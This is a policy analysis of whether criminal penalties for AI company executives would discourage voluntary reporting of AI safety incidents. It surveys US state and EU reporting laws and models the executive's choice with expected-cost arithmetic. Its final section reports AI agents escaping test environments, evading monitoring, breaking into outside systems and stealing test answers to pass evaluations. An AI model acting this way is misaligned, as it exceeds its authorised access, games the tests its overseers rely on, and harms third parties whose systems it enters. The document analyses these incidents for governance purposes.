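# Whether criminal penalties for executives suppress voluntary disclosure of AI safety incidents

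## What AI developers disclose, what they must report, and what executives can be charged with

Frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, often learn of accidents and dangerous abilities in those models before anyone else does. They run the tests and keep the logs, and outsiders mostly rely on what they disclose. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require them to report some of this information. Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to notify an authority of defined events within a set time. Voluntary disclosure means informing a regulator, an affected party or the public about an incident or a capability when no law requires it.

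In 2026 some American legislators proposed making executives of AI developers subject to prosecution over AI safety. One objection is that fear of prison would give executives a reason to keep quiet about safety incidents. How much that objection matters depends on how much disclosure is still voluntary and on what prosecutors can already charge executives with.

### Four things a developer may know

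An AI developer may have four kinds of safety problem to disclose. The first is harm its model has done, such as an AI agent (a model that acts on computers by itself) wiping a hospital's records. The second is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent getting out of its test environment but being shut down before it reaches anyone. The third is a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to give real help with a biological weapon, which testers may find even when no incident has occurred. The fourth is a breach of the company's own safety policy, such as releasing a model without an evaluation it had publicly promised.

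Wei and Heim (2025) made a similar distinction in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, after studying nine safety-critical industries. They count harm events and near misses as incidents, and call a dangerous condition inside a system a hazard until it interacts with the outside world. Their scale leaves out breaches of a company's safety policy, since those concern the company rather than the model. "Incident reporting" mostly covers harm events, though people tend to use the term as if it also covered near misses, hazards and policy breaches.

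### The reporting duties

The American template is the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government checks it, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The study credits SB 53 with inspiring the two laws that followed, in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final form of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, according to a law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, was signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures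 Act*. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, though many of the Illinois duties start a year later.

All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Four events count:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
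- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
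- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The report can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reason the event qualifies and a "short and plain" description, and later additions are optional.

The EU AI Act defines reportable incidents differently. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". Serious incidents are those in which a model directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

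This definition is broader than the American lists for physical harm. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, points out that the drafters wrote it for finished AI systems and never adapted it when they added rules for models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, try to fix this by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither binds a court. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and it is uncertain whether it covers a model that a company uses only in-house.

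The firm reporting deadlines are in the code. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists a deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code allows ten days for a death and fifteen for the other harms. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two-day limit applies once a signatory reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption.

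| Law | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

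In all three states, a developer must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

None of these laws carries a criminal penalty for failing to report, and none holds executives liable. The American penalties are civil, and the state attorney general has to sue the company for them. The EU fine is administrative and falls on the provider. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). New York's definition of a "person" includes individuals, so an individual could in theory be a developer, but this does not make a chief executive liable for the company's failure to report.

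The state laws require every frontier developer to report, but only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be penalized for failing to. For a company just over that threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU ceiling for the same company would be roughly fifteen times as high.

### What the law leaves to the company

Many incidents that have already caused harm need not be reported under the state laws. If a criminal uses a model to help kill one person, no report seems to be required, because the developer has not obviously lost control of the model and one death is far below the threshold of fifty. An autonomous cyberattack that costs its victims $900 million and injures nobody would not require a report either, unless the model also deceived its developer in the process. The EU duty would plausibly cover both incidents, with the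 attack covered through the Commission's guidelines.

The gap is much wider for near misses. Of the four American categories, only the one on deception can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it depends on whether the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI thinks no developer can judge that with confidence, so a company that would rather not report can presumably decide that the episode doesn't qualify. It is unclear whether the EU duty covers near misses. Lawyers still disagree about whether any law required OpenAI to report that its models had broken into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. California may come to require reports of such events, because Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that includes them.

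None of these laws treats a dangerous capability as an incident, but developers must disclose some information about such capabilities in other ways. When a large developer releases a new frontier model in one of the three states, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. In Europe, signatories of the code give the AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before putting the model on the market.

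The word "any" is a weakness because a developer that assesses less has less to send, as LawAI observes of the California rule. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a company that believes its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public has no duty to tell California's emergency office. SB 53 does protect safety employees who report such a danger to the attorney general or a federal authority.

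In all three states, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a breach of the framework is itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. (In Illinois that duty begins in 2028.) Yet no provision requires the company to report the breach. It may not lie about its compliance, and from 2028 SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year and publish the auditor's account of any material deviations, with redactions. Until then, a company that discloses a breach gives the attorney general grounds for a case against it, and the statutes guarantee it nothing in return. The sums are small, but they already create the kind of disincentive this report examines, without any threat to executives. Wei and Heim make the general point that a voluntary channel to a regulator does not work if the prospect of fines deters the people who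 are supposed to use it.

Mandatory reports also have little protection from enforcement. An Illinois developer must send its incident report to the attorney general, who is also the only official able to sue over violations. New York's office must consider passing reports on to that state's attorney general. Nothing in the three statutes stops the state from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. The European code goes slightly further. In its tenth recital, as given in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognize that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", though this is a statement of principle and protects nobody from a fine.

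Even when developers must report an incident to the state, telling victims or the public is usually voluntary. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and promise only an annual summary without names, which California will first publish in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. None requires the developer to tell the victim, although other laws, such as those on personal-data breaches, sometimes do. Elsewhere, developers often have no duty to report at all. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

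### What prosecutors can charge an executive with

American prosecutors can charge a company with crimes that its employees commit on the job and at least partly for its benefit. The company then pays a fine, and its shareholders bear the cost. Prosecutors can also charge the employee or executive personally, and that person cannot pass a prison sentence on to anyone else. A disclosure may therefore do little harm to the company but great harm to the individual who has to approve it, or the reverse.

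The type of offense also matters. Some offenses punish causing a harm or failing to prevent it. Others, called concealment offenses, punish hiding, falsifying or failing to report an event, regardless of who caused it. Most of the criminal charges an AI executive risks today are for concealment offenses.

The broadest such offense is the federal crime of false statements, section 1001 of the criminal code. Anyone who knowingly and willfully tells a material lie in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction faces up to five years in prison, even if the lie was not told under oath. The section also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts require that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose it. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the concealment convictions of David Safavian, a former official, because no rule had clearly obliged him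 to volunteer what he left out. Section 1001 would not usually cover a lie in a report to a California or New York office, because such a report is not normally a federal matter, but state law may. New York, for example, makes it a felony to file a written statement with a state office knowing it is false and intending to defraud the state.

Under section 1519, an obstruction law that Congress added in 2002 after the Enron scandal, a person who destroys, alters or falsifies records to impede a federal investigation faces up to twenty years in prison, even if the investigation has not begun. An executive who orders staff to delete an escaped agent's logs because regulators might ask for them risks prosecution under this section, even if the escape broke no law.

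Securities fraud law works in a similar way. It punishes willful deception of investors with up to twenty years in prison, at private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones, but it generally does not punish silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a civil case, the Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission does not violate the rule against misleading statements, while a half-truth can. An executive therefore risks prosecution for assuring investors that the company follows its safety policy while knowing that it does not, but usually not for never raising the subject. Silence becomes riskier once the company offers shares to the public, because it must then describe its material risks.

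California has a rarer kind of law, which makes failing to report a danger a crime in itself. Under Section 387 of its penal code, a manager who actually knows of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice must inform the state's workplace-safety agency within fifteen days, or immediately if death or great bodily harm is imminent. The danger has to fall under some agency's regulatory authority, and it is unclear whether the risks of an AI model do.

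Executives are harder to charge with crimes of causing harm, because prosecutors normally have to prove a guilty state of mind. Federal hacking law, for instance, requires intent, which is difficult to prove when an AI model carried out the intrusion. The main exception is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which a court can convict an executive who had the power to prevent certain violations, even one who took no part in them and did not know of them.

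The doctrine comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a small company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the shipments were mislabeled or adulterated. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on a verdict for the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although he had no personal connection with the shipments. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that Congress had chosen to place the risk on people who could at least inform themselves about the danger, rather than on a public that was helpless against it.

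*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with some 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, wrote to Park about the problem, and found signs of rodents again when they returned. Park testified that he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction, which carried a total fine of $250. It held that prosecutors must show that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the officer failed to do so.

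In Park, the Court also recognized a defense for officers who were powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If an officer presents evidence of this, the government must prove otherwise beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court said the law demands the highest standard of foresight and vigilance, but not what is "objectively impossible". Delegating did not make Park himself powerless, partly because earlier trouble at a Philadelphia warehouse had warned him that he could not rely on his system.

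A first offense under the food and drug statute is a misdemeanor punishable by up to one year in prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for Austin and Peter DeCoster, the owner and the chief operating officer of an Iowa egg producer whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors had not identified anyone at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated when it sold them.

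The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies only through particular statutes, chiefly those on food and drugs. Congress also wrote responsible corporate officers into the criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 contain no criminal offenses, so the doctrine cannot be used to charge executives under them.

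## How the threat of prosecution changes the decision to report

Suppose a legislature made executives criminally liable for certain safety incidents. Months later, an AI agent at a frontier developer escapes its test environment and enters a customer's systems, and engineers shut it down before it does any damage. No law requires a report, and nobody outside the company has noticed. The executive who decides whether to tell anyone now has a personal reason to hesitate. The strength of that reason depends mostly on how likely punishment is after a report and after silence, and much less on how severe the punishment is.

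### The basic comparison

Let S be the sanction for the incident, counting everything a conviction would cost the executive: prison, fines, a ruined career. Let q be the chance that a report leads to that sanction. The detection probability, p, is the chance that an unreported incident comes to light anyway. K is any extra penalty for having concealed it. Reporting then has an expected cost of qS, and silence has an expected cost of p(S + K). Reporting is cheaper when

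qS < p(S + K)

Suppose the sanction's harm to the executive, S, is 100 in arbitrary units. A report leads to the sanction half the time (q = 0.5), an unreported incident surfaces one time in ten (p = 0.1), and there is no penalty for concealment (K = 0). The expected harm is 50 from reporting and 10 from silence, so the executive keeps quiet. If the legislature doubles the sanction, the expected harm rises to 100 from reporting and 20 from silence, and the gap grows from 40 to 80.

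Now suppose prosecutors offer leniency (a reduced penalty, or none) to a wrongdoer who reports and cooperates. If the executive trusts the offer enough to put q at 0.05, the expected penalty is 5 for reporting and still 10 for silence. Doubling the sanction now makes reporting more attractive, because the expected penalties rise to 10 for reporting and 20 for silence.

If K is zero and there are no other downsides to either choice, S multiplies both sides and cancels out. The executive reports if q is smaller than p and stays silent if it is larger, and a harsher sanction only strengthens the existing preference. The claim that prosecuting executives suppresses disclosure is therefore incomplete without an account of what happens to those who report and how likely those who stay silent are to be caught.

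Aеxecutive's incentive to report depends on both the penalty for concealment, K, and the chance of detecting it, p. Without leniency, if p is 0.1, K has to exceed 400, four times the sanction for the incident, before reporting becomes the better choice. If p is 0.4, K only has to exceed 25. The required K also grows in proportion to the incident sanction, S, so a legislature that raises the penalty for incidents but not the penalty for hiding them can lead an executive who would have reported to stay silent, as the last two rows of the table show.

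| Case | S | q | p | K | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Sanction doubled | 200 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Leniency | 100 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Leniency, sanction doubled | 200 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Concealment penalty | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 60 |
| Concealment penalty, sanction doubled | 200 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 500 | 100 | 70 |

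When disclosure is truly voluntary, K is zero unless the executive later commits a concealment offense, such as deleting logs. The starting case therefore describes most near misses at AI developers more accurately than the rows with a large K.

### Lawsuits, reputation and the rewards of candor

A report can also lead to lawsuits and lost customers, whether or not a prosecutor files charges. Suppose these losses come to 20 whenever the incident becomes known. In the leniency case, the executive can now expect to lose 25 by reporting and 12 (a tenth of 120) by staying silent, so silence is the better choice despite the prosecutor's generous offer. Full immunity wouldn't change that, since reporting would still mean a loss of 20.

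Two things could make reporting the better choice again. If the regulator keeps the report confidential, customers and claimants may never hear of it, and most of the loss of 20 disappears. Or the public may punish a cover-up more than an incident. If discovery after silence means a reputational loss of 200 instead of 20, the expected loss from silence is 30, which is more than the loss from reporting.

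Cyberattacks offer some evidence on how managers handle bad news of this kind. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light, and by about 0.7% for a disclosed one. The withheld attacks were probably more severe to begin with, so the difference probably reflects more than investors' reaction to the concealment. The study concludes that managers withhold severe attacks and volunteer mild ones. It also estimates that managers disclose when investors already see about a 40% likelihood of an attack. The data exclude attacks that nobody discovered, so the real amount of withholding is presumably larger.

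A developer that describes its own near misses may also gain the trust of customers, regulators and its own researchers, and some executives just think it's right to warn people. These benefits explain why companies disclose anything when no law requires it, and a new criminal sanction would deter reporting only if it outweighed them. Suppose candor is worth 20 to the executive, with q at 0.5 and p at 0.1, and ignore lawsuits. With no criminal sanction, the executive reports. With S at 40, the expected net loss is 0 from reporting (20 minus 20) and 4 from silence, so the executive still reports. With S at 100, the expected net loss is 30 from reporting and 10 from silence, so the executive stays silent. The choice changes when S passes 50.

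Severity therefore does matter for people who would otherwise have spoken up. As long as q is above p, a harsh sanction stops disclosures that would mostly continue under a mild one.

### What a reporter should pay

Leniency doesn't have to make people careless, as Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, each person would gain something from a harmful act. The authorities examine people at random, with probability p, and impose a sanction S on the offenders they find. A person commits the act if the gain is at least pS. If the authorities also offer a smaller but certain sanction, r, to anyone who confesses, offenders accept when r is no more than pS.

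Suppose offenders who report themselves face a penalty r, while those who don't face a penalty S with probability p. If the authorities set r equal to pS, or slightly less, offenders confess, and their expected penalty barely changes. With S at 100 and p at 0.1, an offender who reports pays 10 or slightly less, which is about 90% below the full penalty but almost the same as the expected penalty for staying silent. Almost the same people therefore commit the act as before, and the authorities save money because they no longer have to investigate those who have confessed.

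The discount for confessing should be S(1 − p), where S is the penalty and p is the probability of being punished without a confession. A confession therefore deserves a large reduction when investigators have little evidence and a small one when they are close to proving the case. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual reductions were often too small given the odds of punishment. When only a company's own logs record an incident, p is low, so an effective discount for AI executives would have to be very large.

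Leniency for executives who report incidents should still be only partial. If they face no penalty after reporting, an executive who plans to report every incident has no criminal-law reason to prevent any of them.

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, tested the theory in a computer laboratory. Their subjects earned money from production and could give up some of it to make an accident less likely. The experimenters audited them at a known rate and fined them for any accident the audit found. In six of the seven versions, subjects could also disclose an accident themselves. Many did so when the fine for disclosing was below the expected fine for not disclosing. But subjects took less care to avoid accidents when the fine for disclosing was lower.

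When the subjects learned of accidents for free, a well-chosen fine produced many disclosures without reducing care, but when they had to pay to find out, getting a significant number of disclosures meant more accidents. Theory predicts this, because people who have to pay to check need a bigger discount on the fine to make checking worthwhile, and an accident then costs them less than it did before. The subjects were risking their earnings and not their liberty, so we can learn little about executives from the sizes of these effects.

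### Why liability can stop a company from looking

AI developers have to spend money to find safety problems, because they must record what their agents do, test models for dangerous abilities and have skilled people investigate anomalies. Legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that corporate liability can discourage this kind of work. When a company polices itself, it reduces its liability by deterring some wrongdoing, but increases it by making the authorities more likely to learn about the rest.

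Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example in which five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect each offense with a probability of 1/5. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the probability rises to 1/2. If the company pays a fine F for each detected offense, it expects to pay F without monitoring and 1.5F with it, plus the cost of monitoring. So it doesn't monitor, and no increase in F will change that.

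If monitoring deters more wrongdoing than in the example, or exposes less of it, a higher fine makes monitoring more attractive rather than less. For instance, if monitoring leaves two offenders and a detection probability of 1/3, the expected fines fall to two-thirds of F.

Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to make the penalty depend on whether the company monitored, investigated and reported. In the simplest version, a company that does all this properly owes nothing for the offenses that still occur, so finding them doesn't increase its liability. They prefer a mixed version in which even a diligent company keeps some liability, so that it still pays for the harm its business does. Courts would have to judge what proper monitoring is, which is hard when each company needs something different. It would be harder still in AI, where testing methods change from year to year.

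Their examples concern deliberate wrongdoing by employees, though they argue that the same basic structure suits accidents for which a company is strictly liable. Companies also fear creating evidence when the wrong wasn't deliberate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes companies burying forensic findings after cyberattacks to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is no reason to expect AI to be an exception. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, describe the same fear among polluters, whose internal audits can give regulators a "roadmap" for prosecution.

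A concealment penalty threatens only executives who know there is something to conceal, so it can give them a reason not to investigate. Suppose S is 100, q is 0.5, p is 0.4 and K is 50. An executive who knows about an incident faces an expected penalty of 50 for reporting it (qS) and 60 for staying silent (p(S + K)), and so reports it, as the legislature intended. An executive who never ordered an investigation faces an expected penalty of 40 (pS), the lowest of the three, because the incident may still surface but there was no concealment to punish.

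The figure of 40 assumes an offense for which ignorance is no defense, like those under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. If prosecutors have to prove knowledge of the incident, an executive who doesn't look risks almost no penalty. Courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, which limits this tactic, but it is hard to prove that someone declined to fund an evaluation to avoid its results. Even under the doctrine, executives gain little by looking, since a thorough investigation that finds a violation is not in itself a defense.

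### The value of early repair

The theory so far treats a report mainly as a way to save on policing. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added the benefit of cleaning up. A polluter that reports always cleans up, while one that stays silent does so only if the authorities catch it. Suppose prompt repair would avoid harm worth 600. With p at 0.1, a silent polluter makes the repair one time in ten, so each report is worth 540 to everyone else, before counting any savings on enforcement. Innes also found that the government can set stiffer penalties for non-reporters at no cost, because offenders report and never pay them, so it needs fewer inspections.

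The analogy with AI is imperfect. A developer that hides an agent's escape will probably still fix its own test environment to prevent another one, but it can't secretly fix anyone else's systems. The customer whose server the agent entered may still be vulnerable, and other developers may be running agents in environments with the same flaw. The benefit of early repair therefore depends heavily on whom the executive tells. A confidential report that stays in a regulator's files protects the executive's reputation but doesn't help the customer or other developers, unless the regulator can warn them without naming the source.

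### When the company gains and the executive loses

The executive who has to approve a report may lose by it even when the shareholders would gain. Suppose an incident will cost the company $100 million if it reports and $1 billion if outsiders discover it, and the probability of discovery, p, is 0.3. Silence then has an expected cost of $300 million, so reporting would save the shareholders $200 million on average. If the chief executive's personal penalty, S, is 100 and q is 0.5, the expected penalty is 50 for reporting (qS) and 30 for silence (pS). The executive therefore keeps quiet, and the shareholders are not told that there was a decision to make.

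A company can sometimes offset an executive's personal risk from reporting by promising to cover legal costs and fines, as far as the law allows, but it can't make up for prison. Adding personal criminal liability can therefore undo a corporate leniency program that was working well. Arlen and Kraakman note that by the time wrongdoing surfaces, the manager has often retired or moved to another firm. This further weakens the executive's reason to report, because former executives can still be prosecuted, while the damage to the company falls on whoever is there when the news breaks.

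Angelucci and Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, built a model with separate sanctions for an employer and an employee. The employee can do something harmful, such as skipping a tedious safety rule, and the employer can monitor the employee and report what it finds. They conclude that the authorities should give the reporting employer a partial discount and punish the employee in full. Employees then behave better, because their own employer has a reason to turn them in. (An employee who confesses personally should get a lower sanction than silence would be expected to bring.)

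Offering companies a lower fine for reporting works when the person who decides to report is not the one who would go to prison, as when a junior engineer has disabled a monitor. It fails when the offender is a chief executive who controls the company's reports, because no chief executive will accept a personal conviction to reduce the company's fine. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, found a similar weakness in the federal rules for sentencing companies. Their fine reductions were least adequate for crimes by managers of large firms, where internal detection and investigation matter most.

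An executive who expects a colleague to talk may also rush to report first, even if the company would rather stay silent. Leniency programs for price-fixing rely on this fear. If several executives have to approve a report, the one with the most to lose can block it. Their fears matter less if a safety researcher with no criminal exposure can go to the authorities alone, and the chance that someone will talk raises p for all of the executives. A law that confines liability to one or two senior people and protects everyone else who speaks up would therefore suppress less disclosure than one that threatens the whole chain of command.

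### What the executive has to know, and how risk enters

The inequality assumes that the executive knows an incident has happened, knows that it could count as an offense, and can roughly estimate p, q, S and K. Kaplow and Shavell point out, however, that some offenders underestimate the odds or the size of the sanction, and that some don't realize they have broken a rule. For a new offense, q is the hardest number to estimate because there are no past charging decisions for a lawyer to consult, and a cautious lawyer will assume that it is high. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors to encourage disclosure. These are rules that protect people from specified legal consequences if they meet stated conditions. A clear safe harbor lowers q and makes it easier to estimate.

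I have also assumed that discovery always leads to the sanction, which is too simple. If prosecutors convict only half the executives whose hidden incidents come to light, the expected penalty for silence in the starting case is 5 instead of 10, and leniency at q = 0.05 makes reporting only as good as silence. An executive can also lower p by keeping fewer records, and a harsher S increases the temptation to do so. But a harsher S may also make executives more careful, leaving fewer incidents to report, so a fall in disclosures after a new law would not by itself prove that anyone was hiding incidents.

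The arithmetic also assumes that the executive is neutral about risk, and so considers a certain loss of 10 no worse than a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. This assumption doesn't matter when K is zero, because both choices then risk the same loss and anyone would prefer the smaller chance of it. When the two losses differ, a risk-averse executive will give more weight to a large concealment penalty and will favor a leniency deal that replaces a gamble with a small, known penalty.

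Kaplow and Shavell conjecture that the first year of a prison sentence hurts more than each additional year. This seems right for executives, whose careers may end with the conviction. If so, an executive would rather take a one-in-ten chance of ten years in prison than serve one year for certain, although the expected time is the same. Offering a shorter sentence would therefore persuade few executives to come forward. Many more would do so if it kept them out of prison altogether.

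## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI faced a decision much like the one in the last section, after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. No law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone, but Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's admission is therefore weak evidence of what a developer does when it could keep quiet. Some less famous incidents that came out later are better evidence.

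### How the breach became public

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent of acting on its own. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face didn't learn whose agent it was until the following week. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could attack computer systems, with the safeguards that normally block hacking turned off. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

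On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services during the same episode, and a few more during other tests. On August 26, it published a 37-page technical report. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had requested the analysis and limited it to the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Even so, the analysis found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, far more than the one or two previously assumed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

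OpenAI published embarrassing findings about itself that would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, the company conceded that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant the team's observations were, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also conceded that it had not run its monitoring system on these tests, and that the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

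Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company dates its first alert to July 19 and says its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20. The state of California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on OpenAI's August 5 talk at the Black Hat security conference and reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some login credentials revoked, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realized that it was the attacker. These accounts may be compatible, since OpenAI could have received an alert about its own network before it knew whom its agents had attacked.

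OpenAI had little prospect of keeping its involvement secret. Hugging Face had logs of the attack, was reconstructing it, and had reported the intrusion to the FBI. The detection probability p from the previous section was therefore probably close to 1 by July 20. An executive in that position would gain almost nothing from silence and would risk being accused of a cover-up, so even one who greatly feared prosecution might have spoken up. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting its involvement quickly, but that is not evidence of whether it would disclose an incident it could probably keep secret.

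The extra material is more informative. Hugging Face could not have known that an OpenAI team had seen warning signs in May, though journalists were already reporting in July that there had been warning signs. The intrusions into accounts on other services are a clearer example, because nobody else seems to have announced them first.

### The incidents that came out later

Other developers soon reported intrusions of their own. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law-firm alert of August 3, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) described a new disclosure by Anthropic that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic apparently found these intrusions in its own review, before any victim had gone public. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reported for the Associated Press that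 Meta later attributed a similar intrusion to a "misconfiguration" during testing, and that Google also made a disclosure.

Google's disclosure may have been less voluntary than that suggests. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model "had been caught" hacking other companies. It also puts Anthropic's total at four incidents.

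OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers, and the company disclosed neither incident until outside researchers uncovered them, according to the same digest. *OpenAI's Undisclosed AI Agent Wiki Hijacking* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Security Arsenal, puts the wiki incident at roughly 18,000 posts. It says OpenAI didn't disclose the incident because the company had classified the activity as "misalignment", meaning a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, rather than as a security breach.

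That explanation could be sincere. Companies have long-established procedures for disclosing security breaches but few for disclosing model misbehavior, so an incident classified as research may never reach the people who handle notifications. The explanation is also convenient, since the wiki's operators presumably did not care how OpenAI classified the incident.

On September 23 the New York Times reported at least four more incidents, in which OpenAI's models had hacked or tried to break into government and university websites. Its sources were researchers and government officials, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). Six days later OpenAI said that its models had accessed Australian government systems, according to a Reuters report cited in Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). By then researchers were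 looking for traces of OpenAI's agents, so the company had good reason to expect that any remaining incidents would become public.

OpenAI's silence about the May incidents is what the theory predicts when p is low. But the silence began before any state had opened an investigation of the breach, so the investigations cannot have caused it. In June, the White House issued an executive order telling prosecutors to prioritize cases against people "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data", as Above the Law noted. That might have worried a company lawyer, though there is no sign that it influenced this decision. Embarrassment and the lack of any duty to report would explain the silence just as well.

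### Whether the law required a report

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the breach was a critical safety incident under the state laws, of which only California's was in force in July. Since the breach had caused no injuries and no enormous damage, only the category for deception could apply. An incident must meet all three of its parts:

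- **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible, since the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- **This happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** This was arguably true. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, but presumably not an attack on a real company.
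- **It demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".** They considered this the hardest part to meet. The breach did limited financial harm and injured nobody, and most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential for harm to some degree.

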